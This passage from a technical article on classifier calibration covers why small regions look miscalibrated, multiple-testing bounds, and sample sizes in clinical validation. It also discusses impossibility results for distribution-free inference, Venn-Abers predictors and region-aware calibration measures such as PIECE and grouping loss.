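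Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, study this weighted average under covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. They prove that it approaches the right answer as the data grow if the weights are known and bounded. Under a natural shift, the developer has to estimate the weights, and the guarantee depends on that estimate. In targeted labelling, the developer chose the sampling rates and can calculate the weights directly. The paper's bound on the error grows with the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest weight, which is about 2,200 here, so the bound is far more pessimistic than the 8% loss suggests.

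### Why small regions look miscalibrated

Suppose the model's forecast of 0.90 is exactly right for a region with 20 cases. The chance of seeing exactly 18 correct labels, the count that matches the forecast, is only 29%. The gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, ignoring its direction, averages 5.1 points.

The bias comes from ignoring the direction. Frequencies that are too high and too low cancel out on average, but their absolute values don't. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this folding, because taking the absolute value folds the distribution of the estimated gap at zero. If the true gap is $e$ and the estimate follows a bell curve with standard error $\sigma$, the expected absolute gap is

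$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;e^{-e^2/(2\sigma^2)} + e\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{e}{\sigma}\right)-1\right],$$

where the first $e$ with an exponent is the usual constant 2.718 and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. For a calibrated region the second term vanishes and about $0.8\,\sigma$ remains. For a large true gap the bias nearly disappears, since almost none of the distribution lies on the other side of zero. In their illustration, a true gap of 1 point shows up as 2.5 points on average, while a gap of 4.5 points shows up as 4.7.

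A comparison between groups of different sizes can therefore mislead. If two perfectly calibrated groups both have forecasts of 0.9, but one has 2,000 cases and the other has 20, their average measured gaps are about 0.5 and 5 percentage points, so the small group looks nearly ten times worse. The problem is greatest for well-calibrated models. In the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the bias grew as the true calibration error fell.

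In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise malignant skin lesions in a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photographs, which had about 20 times as many cases from light-skinned patients as from dark-skinned ones. Over 25 splits of the data, the model appeared worse calibrated for dark skin by several measures, including ECE. When they reduced the light-skinned test group to the size of the dark-skinned one, the differences disappeared.

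Cutting the sample also makes real differences harder to detect, which could explain the same result. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore created artificial data from a perfectly calibrated model. ECE was higher on 10% of those data than on all of them, so sample size alone can create the pattern. But we can't tell from their photographs whether the model is equally well calibrated for both groups, because there were too few dark-skinned patients.

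Some metrics correct for this noise, such as the debiased estimator in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019). The bias index from the 504-model study didn't need this correction because it keeps the sign of the difference.

### Checking many regions at once

A developer who worries about rare inputs will rarely check just one region. Suppose there are 50, each with 20 cases, and the model's forecast of 0.90 is exactly right in all of them. The chance that at least one region has 14 or fewer correct labels is

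$$1-(1-0.011)^{50} \approx 43\%.$$

Suppose a model predicts a probability of 90% for 20 independent labelled cases in each of 50 regions, and is calibrated in all of them. The chance that at least one region has 15 or fewer cases where the predicted outcome occurs is 89%, and the chance that at least one has 14 or fewer is 43%. So 14 out of 20, which is fair evidence of miscalibration when only one region is checked, is unremarkable as the worst result among 50.

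The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to 0.001. A region with 20 labelled cases would then raise an alarm only if 12 or fewer of the labels were correct.

A developer may want intervals that hold in every region simultaneously. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an observed frequency $\hat p$ from $n$ independent cases misses the true $p$ by $t$ or more, whatever $p$ is:

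$$P(|\hat p - p| \ge t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With $K$ regions, the chance that at least one estimate misses is at most the sum of the separate chances, $2Ke^{-2nt^2}$. This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a permitted failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 50 regions of 20 cases each and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is plus or minus 44 percentage points, so the interval for the region with 14 correct labels runs from 0.26 to 1. The exact binomial interval with the Bonferroni correction is narrower, from 0.32 to 0.95, but still includes 0.90.

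Most of this width comes from the small number of cases. Hoeffding's margin for a single region of 20 cases is 30 points. Because the number of regions, $K$, appears inside a logarithm, going from 50 regions to 5,000 widens the margin only from 44 to 55 points if each region still has 20 cases. In practice, adding regions leaves fewer cases in each. If a developer has 10,000 cases in total and divides them equally, the margin is 5.5 points with 10 regions, 14 points with 50 and 50 points with 500.

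Gupta and colleagues prove a bound that uses the variance $\hat V$ of the outcomes observed in each region:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(3K/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{3\ln(3K/\delta)}{n}.$$

This bound holds for all regions simultaneously and is tighter than Hoeffding's when outcomes are predictable and cases are plentiful. For a 2-point margin in all 50 regions at $p = 0.9$, Hoeffding's bound requires about 9,500 cases per region, while this one requires about 5,750. With only 20 cases, this bound is useless because its second term alone exceeds 1. If a developer wants a single margin for every region, the region with the fewest cases determines it.

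These bounds hold only if the developer chooses the regions before looking at the outcomes. An analyst who searches the results for the worst region has in effect tested every region the search could have picked, which may be thousands. It is safer to treat 14 out of 20 as a reason to label new cases from that region, and to judge the forecast by those alone.

An alternative to testing each region separately is to run one test across all of them. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025), which concerns skin cancer detection, describes a test by Feng and colleagues that checks for miscalibration in all the subgroups in an audit data set at once, without a predefined list. However, a region with 20 cases still contributes only those 20 cases as evidence.

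### Medical guidance on validation

Medical statisticians have developed the most detailed advice on sample size, because doctors use risk models on individual patients. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show how much results can vary between small validation studies, which test a finished model on new patients. They took a model that predicts whether patients in hospital with covid-19 will deteriorate, and simulated outcomes from the model's own probabilities, so the model was calibrated by construction. They drew calibration curves, which plot observed frequency against predicted risk, for 100 simulated studies of 100 patients each. At a predicted risk of 0.9, the curves ranged from about 0.6 to 1.

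Older rules of thumb require at least 100 patients who have the event and 100 who don't, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues object that precision also depends on the spread of predicted risks. They recommend choosing a target precision for each of several measures, calculating the sample size each target requires, and using the largest.

In the covid-19 example, the hardest measure to estimate precisely is the calibration slope, which shows how the log-odds of the event change as the predicted log-odds change. A calibrated model has a slope of 1, and a slope below 1 means the model's forecasts are too extreme. Estimating the slope with a 95% interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients. In simulated studies of that size, the calibration curves still varied by 5 to 15 points over most of the range of predicted risks.

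This advice applies to a whole population, so a study can follow it and still include very few people from a rare group. If a region containing 0.2% of patients had the same spread of risks and had to meet the same standard, a random sample of the whole population would need about 475,000 people.

Often a decision doesn't require that much precision. Riley and colleagues advise that the curve should at least be precise near the thresholds at which doctors change their decision. Someone who acts on a label whenever it has at least a 40% chance of being right can act after 14 correct labels out of 20, since the single-region interval starts at 46%. If the threshold is 80%, the same interval doesn't settle whether to act, because it includes 80%.

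The calculation also assumes that the model's performance is known in advance, although the study is meant to measure it. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sample Size Calculations for External Validation Studies of Risk Prediction Models*, replace the assumed values with probability distributions based on earlier studies. An investigator can then choose a sample large enough to reach the target precision with, say, 90% probability, and can set separate targets for minority groups. A rare region needs this assurance even when nothing else is uncertain, because the number of cases drawn from it varies by chance. A random sample of 432,000 contains 864 cases from the region on average, so about half of such samples contain fewer. To be 90% sure of getting at least 864, the developer would need a sample of about 451,000.

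A larger validation sample removes only some of the uncertainty about a modelling method. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, separate the uncertainty due to the finite validation sample from that due to the finite training data. In their case study, training data accounted for 12% of the variance of the Brier score and 78% of the variance of the calibration slope. A hospital that wants to know whether one fixed model is calibrated can ignore the training share, but it matters to anyone asking whether the same method would do as well after retraining.

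### The training data behind one patient's forecast

Overall calibration can look stable even when forecasts for individual patients are unstable. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) compares 100 ovarian cancer models that differed only in the random sample used to train them. The middle 95% of the risks the models predicted for a new patient spanned 22 percentage points on average with 400 training patients, and 4 with 10,000. Calibration across the whole population hardly changed.

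Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues (2023), in *Effective sample size*, express this uncertainty as a number of similar patients. They ask how many people exactly like the patient one would have to observe to estimate the risk as precisely as the model does. Rearranging the formula for the standard error gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)},$$

where $\hat p$ is the patient's predicted risk and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)$ is its variance over repeated training samples.

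Of 1,214 heart attack patients in one data set, 28 arrived at hospital in shock. In a logistic regression on age and shock, the effective sample size for those 28 ranged from 22 to 56. A doctor would mislead such a patient by saying that the forecast rests on 1,214 people. Even with 23,034 training patients, a model with 15 predictors left 16 of those patients with an effective sample size below 30.

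Effective sample size reflects only random variation and assumes that the model has the right form. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, 50 had a rare form of a condition. A model that predicts 12% for everyone has an effective sample size of 1,000 for every patient, including those 50, whose risk it underestimates by 38 points. If the model estimates the rare form's risk separately, their effective sample size drops to 50, but their forecast becomes right on average. Thomassen and colleagues note that in logistic regression, effective sample size rises as the predicted risk approaches 0 or 100%, even when the model is extrapolating. Some of the younger heart attack patients had effective sample sizes above 1,214.

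Developers can do a similar calculation before they collect any data. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, apply it to a model that predicts foot ulcers in people with diabetes from three warning signs: loss of feeling, a missing foot pulse and a previous ulcer or amputation. The usual criteria, which are meant to ensure a precise estimate of overall risk and little overfitting, require 453 patients. About 2.1% of patients have all three signs. Their risk is 49%, and a model trained on 453 people would give them a 95% interval from 28% to 70%. Narrowing every patient's interval to 10 percentage points requires 9,126 people because of this small group.

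Those 9,126 people would include about 190 with all three signs. By the simple formula for $n$, estimating a 49% risk that precisely from this group alone would take about 384 people with all three signs, or 18,300 people in total. The model needs half as many because it assumes that the effects of the three signs add up on the log-odds scale, so data from patients with one or two signs also help estimate the risk for patients with all three. If the signs interact, the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong risk.

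The number of patients needed also depends on the clinical threshold. If doctors offer preventive treatment above a risk of 6%, every risk in an interval from 28% to 70% leads to the same decision, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 patients adequate. With a threshold of 20%, they suggest about 1,224. However, *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* states that their shortcut works best when the effective sample size is not small, a limitation that matters for rare groups, and that a full simulation is a useful check.

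In a second example, Riley and colleagues planned a model of acute kidney injury for intensive care patients, 72% of whom were White and 2% Asian. With ethnicity among the predictors and 795 training patients, the average 95% interval was 13 percentage points wide for White patients and 35 points wide for Asian patients. Without ethnicity, and with 511 training patients, it was 17 points wide for both groups. Random variation then affects both groups' forecasts equally, but if Asian patients' risk differs for reasons that the other predictors miss, their forecasts will have an additional error that the intervals don't include.

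## What cannot be guaranteed without assumptions about the data

A labelled sample can show how often an event happens in a group of patients, but a doctor usually wants the probability for one patient. If no two patients in the data have the same record, the data show almost nothing about that probability without an assumption about how different patients' risks are related.

### Two populations with the same data

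Suppose a hospital's records are so detailed that no two patients are alike, and 70% of patients respond to a drug. The population could be uniform, with every patient having a 70% chance of responding, or mixed, with 70% of patients certain to respond and 30% certain not to, scattered among the records without any pattern. A researcher who samples 10,000 patients can't tell which it is, because either population would produce a list of different records with about 70% marked "yes" in no discernible order. Testing the same kind of patient twice would help, since the two results would always agree in the mixed population, but each record appears only once.

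Barber (2020) turns this idea into a proof in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* The proof starts with any population in which inputs never repeat and draws a very large list of $M$ inputs from it. Each input's outcome is permanently fixed by one toss of a coin weighted by its conditional probability. The proof then samples $n$ cases from the list with replacement. The chance that any input comes up twice is at most $n^2/M$, which is 0.0001 for 10,000 cases and a list of a trillion. Without a repeat, nobody can distinguish this sample from one drawn from the original population. But on the list, every conditional probability is 0 or 1 and equals the outcome. A method whose 90% intervals are valid for every population must also be valid for the list, so its intervals must contain the outcome itself at least 90% of the time.

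The same argument works if the fixed values are any random numbers with the right average, not only 0 and 1. An interval that has to allow for all these possibilities must be wide. If every input has the same probability $t$, and the permitted failure rate $\alpha$ is smaller than both $t$ and $1-t$, Barber's lower bound on the average length is

$$1-\frac{\alpha}{2\min(t,\,1-t)}.$$

For $t = 0.7$ and 90% intervals, the lower bound on interval length is 0.83. More data does not reduce this bound, because the formula does not depend on sample size. Intervals can be shorter when outcomes are nearly certain. At $t = 0.98$, where a different formula applies, the bound is 0.10.

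Checking a finished model is no easier. In *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting*, Gao, Parameswaran and Peng (2017) prove that no test using $n$ labelled cases can reliably decide whether a model's forecasts are close to the conditional probabilities if every input occurs with probability below $1/(10n^2)$, which is one in a billion for 10,000 cases. A reliable test would accept a perfect model more than two thirds of the time and a bad one less than a third of the time. For a model that forecasts 70% for everyone, "bad" means an average error above 15 percentage points. In the mixed population, that model's average error is 42 points.

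Gao and colleagues also simulated documents whose true topic probabilities they could calculate. A logistic regression trained on these documents was almost perfectly calibrated, yet its predictions were far from the true probabilities.

### Binning and one-to-one corrections

Calibration is a weaker demand because it groups inputs by their score, but grouping helps only if the groups contain more than one input. If a model never gives two inputs the same score, any injective correction, meaning one that never maps two different scores to the same value, leaves every input in its own group. Platt scaling and temperature scaling are both injective because they pass every score through a strictly increasing curve.

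Gupta and colleagues prove that no injective correction has a calibration guarantee that holds for every model and population and whose error bound shrinks to zero as the calibration set grows. If a correction's output were guaranteed, with probability $1-\alpha$, to be within $\epsilon$ of the true frequency at that score, then the output plus or minus $\epsilon$ would be a valid interval for that frequency. By an argument like Barber's, such intervals must often contain 0 or 1, and for some population their average width is at least $0.5-\alpha$. The intervals are at most $2\epsilon$ wide, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.2 for a 90% guarantee, however large the calibration set is.

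Binning avoids this problem because it merges scores into a limited number of groups, each of which can collect many cases. If a developer recalibrates with $K$ bins fixed in advance, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the resulting ECE is on average at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{2n}}$$

for every model and every population. With 10,000 calibration cases, that is 0.022 for 10 bins and 0.071 for 100. The bound that Gupta and colleagues prove for many regions at once applies to bins too, and they prefer bins with roughly equal numbers of cases so that none is too empty.

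The same divide applies to measurement. Adding $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ to the measured binned ECE gives an upper limit on the true binned ECE that holds with probability $1-\delta$. For 10,000 cases and 95% confidence, this adds 2.4 percentage points. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no such informative limit exists for the unbinned ECE of a model whose scores never repeat. Suppose the true probability is 0.7 for every input, and the model's forecasts are all different but extremely close to 0.7. Its ECE is almost zero, but any valid 95% upper limit will be about 0.42 or more in at least 95% of samples.

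Temperature scaling may still calibrate a model well if its curve suits the data, and it needs few cases because it fits only one number. But a developer who relies on it is assuming that the curve has the right shape.

The guarantee for binning covers only the average over each bin. The model that predicts 12% for every patient, whichever form of the condition they have, effectively puts them all in a single bin. Its guarantee is as tight as possible, but its forecast for the rare form is badly wrong.

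### Effective support size

Inputs that never repeat are one extreme, and a handful of categories with thousands of cases each are the other. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, study what happens in between. They measure the variety of inputs by the effective support size, the smallest number of distinct inputs that together hold at least $1-\gamma$ of the probability:

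$$M_\gamma = \min\{\,|S| : P(X \in S) \ge 1-\gamma\,\}.$$

Ten attributes with four values each allow more than a million combinations, but if 5,000 of these cover 90% of people, the effective support size at $\gamma = 0.1$ is at most 5,000.

If $M$ inputs are equally likely, a sample of $n$ cases contains on average $n(n-1)/2M$ pairs with the same input. These pairs distinguish the uniform population from the mixed one. Suppose a model forecasts $\mu(x)$, and two cases with the same input $x$ have outcomes $y_1$ and $y_2$. The product

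$$\big(y_1-\mu(x)\big)\big(y_2-\mu(x)\big)$$

has an average of $(p^*(x)-\mu(x))^2$, the model's squared error at that input, because the chance parts of two independent outcomes cancel out. For a model that forecasts 0.7 for everyone, the product averages 0 in the uniform population and 0.21 in the mixed one. A single case can't provide this information, since $(y-\mu(x))^2$ averages 0.21 in both.

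The number of pairs also determines how precise the estimate can be. In the uniform population, the average product over $N$ pairs has a standard error of $0.21/\sqrt{N}$. Since $N$ is about $n^2/2M$, this noise is proportional to $\sqrt{M}/n$. But the product estimates a squared error, so the smallest error that it can reveal is proportional to the square root of the noise:

$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}.$$

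Lee and Barber prove that no assumption-free interval can have an average width below a constant times this quantity or 1, whichever is smaller. They also construct intervals that shrink at the same rate if the initial model is accurate enough. The numbers for 10,000 cases are as follows.

| Effective support size $M$ | Expected pairs with the same input | Scale of the width |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500,000 | 0.03 |
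| 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.005 | 1 |

The threshold is at $M = n^2$, where almost no input appears more than once in the sample. When $M$ is above this threshold, extra data do not narrow the intervals until the sample size $n$ passes $\sqrt{M}$. With ten billion equally likely inputs, a developer would need more than 100,000 cases before the intervals began to narrow.

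The 0.32 in the table shows how the width scales, but the actual width also depends heavily on constants. For 90% intervals in the uniform population, Lee and Barber's lower bound never rises above about 0.06, although Barber's bound of 0.83 applies there if inputs never repeat. The intervals they construct, on the other hand, are too wide. With 10,000 cases and a million equally likely inputs, their formula gives a margin of more than 60 on each side of the forecast, even for a perfect model, so the interval always runs from 0 to 1. They leave a practical version to future work.

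Unlabelled data don't relax the limit. Lee and Barber's lower bound stays the same even if we know exactly how often each input occurs, because the missing information is about outcomes. An archive of ten million unlabelled scans therefore doesn't help a hospital get an assumption-free interval for a single scan.

### Intervals for inputs that never appeared

With a million equally likely inputs and 10,000 cases, about 99% of new inputs are absent from the sample. Below the threshold, informative intervals for these inputs are still possible in principle. In Lee and Barber's construction, the developer trains a model on half of the data and uses repeated inputs in the other half to estimate the model's typical error. The developer then puts the same margin around every forecast, including those for unseen inputs. Chance determines which inputs repeat, so the repeats can be used to estimate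 the typical error across all inputs, much as a tax office can use a random audit to estimate the error rate in all returns.

Such a guarantee holds on average over inputs, so it may not hold for the rarest ones. If a region holds 0.2% of inputs, 90% intervals can miss the true probability for every input in it, as long as they contain it for 90.2% of the others. The evidence also comes mostly from common inputs, because an input that is ten times rarer produces a hundred times fewer pairs. The construction can exclude the rarest inputs, up to a total probability of $\gamma$. The margin could therefore be equally narrow for common and rare inputs, even if the model is accurate on the common ones and badly wrong on the rare ones.

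A separate guarantee for each input is possible when there are only $K$ different inputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a method that applies Hoeffding's inequality to each input's cases and assigns the interval from 0 to 1 to any input without cases. But the intervals' average width scales as $\sqrt{K/n}$, where $n$ is the total number of cases, so they are useful only when $K$ is well below $n$. With 10,000 cases and 10,000 equally likely inputs, that scale is 1, compared with 0.10 for a guarantee that holds only on average.

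### Guarantees for every group

Prediction intervals, which are meant to contain the outcome itself, have a similar limit. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Conformal prediction, a standard way of building such intervals, sets the margin from the model's errors on held-out cases, so that the range contains the outcome for at least 95% of new patients on average. But the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else.

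Ideally, the 95% coverage would hold for each patient's exact record. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible without assumptions, unless the intervals have infinite average length at almost every input that doesn't repeat. Barber and colleagues therefore consider a weaker guarantee, that the failure rate is at most $\alpha$ in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall failure rate to $\alpha\delta$. With $\alpha$ = 5% and $\delta$ = 10%, only 0.5% of all intervals fail, so even if every failure falls in a group with 10% of the patients, only 5% of that group's intervals fail.

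To keep the failure rate at 10% or less in every group with 0.2% of patients, a developer could use intervals that contain the outcome for 99.98% of all patients. These intervals would usually be too wide to use, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method does essentially better than this crude one.

The requirement is so hard to meet because "every group" includes groups that nobody could describe, such as a scattered set of patients who happen to have had unusual outcomes. Without assumptions, one can't rule out that such patients really are different. Barber and colleagues show that the guarantee is easier to meet if it covers only a restricted collection of groups, such as patients within a certain distance of one another. How much easier depends on how complex the collection is. Multicalibration restricts the groups in a similar way for predicted probabilities.

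### What smoothness buys

The mixed population is a problem because neighbouring records can have opposite outcomes. A smoothness assumption rules out such a population by limiting how fast the conditional probability can change between nearby inputs. The exponent $\beta$ measures how smooth the conditional probability is. With $\beta = 1$, two inputs' probabilities differ by at most a constant $L$ times the distance between them.

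A developer can then estimate the probability at an input by averaging the outcomes of all cases within a distance $r$. The neighbours' probabilities differ from the right one by up to about $r^\beta$. In $d$ dimensions there are about $n r^d$ neighbours, so the random error is about $1/\sqrt{n r^d}$. A larger $r$ reduces the random error but increases the bias. The two are equal at $r = n^{-1/(2\beta+d)}$, where the error is about

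$$n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}.$$

Lee and Barber cite this as the length that confidence intervals can achieve when $\beta$ is known. With $\beta = 1$, ten dimensions and a million cases, the scale is $10^{-6/12}$, or about 0.32. Halving it would take $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times as many cases, or about four billion. In two dimensions, a million cases give a scale of about 0.03.

These figures are for inputs spread evenly over the space. Where cases are 500 times sparser, the same balance of bias and noise applies with $n/500$ in place of $n$, which raises the scale in ten dimensions from 0.32 to 0.53.

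Stronger assumptions allow much stronger guarantees. If a logistic regression has exactly the right form, its typical error scales as $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is about 0.003 for $d = 10$ features and $n$ = one million cases. Barber also notes that if high-dimensional data vary in only a few directions, the rate may depend on the number of those directions instead of the full dimension. This is one reason methods based on neighbours can still work for photographs with millions of pixels.

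Nobody can verify smoothness from the data alone, because a sample from the mixed population looks just like one from the uniform population. Barber summarises earlier results showing that a method cannot learn $\beta$ from the data and adjust its intervals to match if the interval must be valid at a given input. If the interval only has to be valid for most inputs, its length can adapt to functions up to twice as smooth as the assumed minimum. In either case, someone has to choose that minimum from knowledge of the subject.

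Liu, Cai and Li (2023) are more optimistic in *Distribution-Free Model-Agnostic Regression Calibration via Nonparametric Methods*, where they consider the definitions behind earlier impossibility results impractical or too conservative. They estimate quantiles of numerical outcomes for individual inputs, such as the level of demand that a shop will exceed one day in ten. Under a smoothness assumption with $\beta = 1$, their squared error falls as $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, which matches the rate above and is the best possible. They also suggest fitting a good model first and averaging only its errors over neighbouring inputs. These errors usually vary less between inputs than the outcomes do, so $L$ is smaller.

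Yet Liu and colleagues also prove that convergence can be arbitrarily slow without a smoothness assumption. They therefore agree with Barber on the mathematics but differ on how reasonable it is to assume smoothness. The assumption is usually reasonable for age or blood pressure, but much less safe for genetic data, where a single mutation, such as one in BRCA1, can drastically raise the risk of cancer.

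### Outputs that need no smoothness

The average over a region is the same in the uniform and mixed populations, so an interval for it is valid in both. If 14 of 20 labels in a region are correct, the exact interval for the average is 0.46 to 0.88, which assumes only that the 20 cases are an independent random sample from the region. But this interval is only for the region's average, and each member's probability could still be 0 or 1. Lee and Barber suggest that their method might cover the averages of more regions than there are cases if the guarantee only had to hold on average across regions.

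A second possibility is to give two probabilities instead of one. A Venn-Abers predictor, which Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, introduced, adds the new case to the data with outcome 0, fits a rising step function from scores to probabilities (isotonic regression), and reads off the value for the new case, $p_0$. It then repeats this with outcome 1 to get $p_1$. The value on each step is the frequency of the event among the cases there. If the new case joins 20 others, 14 of which had the event, the pair is

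$$p_0 = \tfrac{14}{21} \approx 0.67, \qquad p_1 = \tfrac{15}{21} \approx 0.71.$$

If it has a step to itself, the pair is 0 and 1.

Vovk and Petej prove that, of the two probabilities, the one computed by assuming the outcome that actually happens is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the new case has the event, so that 15 of the 21 cases on the step have it. Since all the cases come from the same population, any of the 21 was equally likely to be the new one, so the chance that the new one has the event is 15/21. However, nobody can tell which of the two probabilities to use until the outcome is known.

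Such a pair is not a confidence interval, and the theorem doesn't imply that the true probability lies between the two values. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026), a comparison of recalibration methods, wrongly describes the range as certain to contain it. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true probability of 0.6 or 0.8, and both lie outside the pair. The guarantee also holds only on average over repeated draws of the data, so it doesn't ensure calibration for a developer's particular calibration set.

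When a decision needs a single number, a common formula is $p_1/(1-p_0+p_1)$, which gives 0.68 here. *Large-scale probabilistic predictors with and without guarantees of validity* (2015) introduced faster versions of the method, one of which consistently beat Platt scaling and ordinary isotonic regression in the paper's experiments. Vovk and Petej combine the two probabilities only to compare methods, and they advise users to keep both because the gap between them indicates how uncertain the prediction is.

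Whether the gap between $p_0$ and $p_1$ can be used to detect rare inputs depends on the version of the method. The original retrains the whole model twice for every new case. A flexible model that memorises isolated cases would put $p_0$ near 0 and $p_1$ near 1 for an unusual input, and this wide gap is a useful warning. The version in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* keeps the model fixed and refits only the step function. This takes much less computation, but a rare input with a common score will share its step with many ordinary cases, so its $p_0$ and $p_1$ will be close together.

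van der Laan and Alaa (2025), in *Generalized Venn and Venn-Abers Calibration with Applications in Conformal Prediction*, extend the approach to other kinds of prediction, including numerical outcomes. Their method produces a set of predictions that contains at least one perfectly calibrated one, again on average over calibration sets. The set widens when calibration data are scarce, and if each bin holds only one case, it includes every possible value.

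Without assumptions, the only possible interval for a region with no labelled cases is 0 to 1, which is in effect an abstention. A prediction set can also abstain, by including both "yes" and "no", but it may do so even when the probabilities are known. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a population in which every case has a 50% chance of the event. Even someone who knew this would have to include both outcomes for at least 80% of cases to be right 90% of the time. A set with both outcomes can therefore mean either that the event is as likely as not or that there are no data. An interval for the region's average probability distinguishes these cases, since it would be close to 0.5 in the first and run from 0 to 1 in the second.

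A hospital that wants to refer poorly supported cases to a doctor should therefore select them by the width of that interval or by the number of labelled cases in the region. Most of the referred patients will have rare conditions, and referral will help them only if the doctor has information that the model lacks.

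## Measuring calibration region by region

A developer who suspects that a model is miscalibrated in a particular region can count the correct labels there and compute an interval. Often the developer doesn't know which regions to suspect and wants a score that would reveal a bad one. ECE is a poor choice because errors in different regions can cancel out and a small region has almost no weight.

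### Cancellation and vanishing weight

Xiong and colleagues give an example of cancellation with two equally large groups of inputs. The model's labels are right 50% of the time in the low-proximity group and 90% of the time in the high-proximity group, but the model gives every label a confidence of 0.7. Since 70% of all the labels are right, the ECE is 0, even though the model is 20 points overconfident in the low-proximity group and 20 points underconfident in the high-proximity group.

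Errors in different regions cancel only if the regions share predictions. A region with its own predictions adds a separate term to the ECE, weighted by the region's share of cases. A region with 0.2% of cases therefore adds at most 0.002, even if the model is certain of every label there and always wrong. A calibration error of 20 percentage points adds at most 0.0004. That is too little to notice, because chance alone gives a perfectly calibrated model a measured ECE of about 0.009 when it is tested on 10,000 cases in 15 equal bins with forecasts near 0.9.

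Some theoretical guarantees use this weighting on purpose. Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, study classifiers with many classes. They sort predictions into bins and define the error for bin $v$ and class $j$ as

$$P(\text{bin } v)\;\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f_j(X)-Y_j \mid \text{bin } v]\,\big|.$$

One version of their guarantee limits the largest of these errors to $\epsilon$. Any bin that holds less than a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs then meets the guarantee whatever its forecasts are, so their algorithm needs to correct only the larger bins. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, it can skip every bin that holds less than 1% of inputs. The bins group predictions rather than inputs, but a rare region with distinctive predictions could fall into one of these small bins.

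Bairaktari and Nguyen have good reason to use the weighting, because without it the largest gap could lie in a bin so rare that no practical sample would reveal it. The number of cases their algorithm needs grows roughly as $1/\epsilon^2$. Covering a 20-point error in a bin with 0.2% of inputs would require $\epsilon = 0.0004$, and therefore about 625 times as many cases as $\epsilon = 0.01$.

### Splitting cases by proximity

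A regional measure has to group inputs somehow, because continuous predictors such as age leave few identical ones, as Ebrahim notes. Xiong and colleagues group cases by confidence and proximity together. If $\hat Y$ is the predicted label, $\hat P$ its confidence and $D$ the input's proximity, their proximity-informed expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{PIECE} = \mathbb{E}\,\big|\,P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P, D) - \hat P\,\big|.$$

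In the two-group example, each group has a gap of 0.2, so PIECE is 0.2. PIECE is never smaller than ECE, because it takes the absolute value of each group's gap before averaging, so positive and negative gaps can't cancel.

Estimating PIECE involves sorting cases into 15 confidence bins and 10 proximity bins, then averaging the gaps over the 150 cells, weighted by the number of cases in each. The calculation requires the model's confidence, the true label and a feature vector for each input. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* lists the need for feature vectors as a disadvantage. A developer who receives only probabilities from someone else's model would have to get the features elsewhere.

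Dividing the data into more cells also increases noise. With 10,000 cases, each cell holds about 67. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every label a confidence near 0.9 will still have a measured PIECE of about 0.029, three times its measured ECE. A PIECE well above the ECE is therefore weak evidence of proximity bias unless the difference is larger than a calibrated model would have on the same number of cases.

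Like the bias index, PIECE pools equally sparse regions, so opposite errors in two of them can still cancel within a cell. A region with 0.2% of cases makes up only a fiftieth of the lowest proximity bin and still can't add more than 0.002 to the total.

### Grouping loss

The Brier score offers another way to detect differences between inputs that receive the same forecast. Its avoidable part is the average squared distance between the forecast and the conditional probability, and this splits further. If $c(X)$ is the true frequency of the event among all inputs with the same forecast as $X$, then

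$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-Y)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f-c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(c-p^*)^2\big]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[p^*(1-p^*)\big]}_{\text{irreducible}}.$$

The middle term is the grouping loss, the variance of the conditional probability among inputs that share a forecast. For the model that predicts 12% for every patient, the calibration term is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.0076, which is all of its avoidable error. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a model always predicts 1/2 but the true probability is either 0.9 or 0.1. That model is calibrated, and 0.16 of its Brier score of 0.25 is grouping loss. A one-to-one recalibration can't reduce that loss, because it changes a group's forecast but not which inputs belong to the group.

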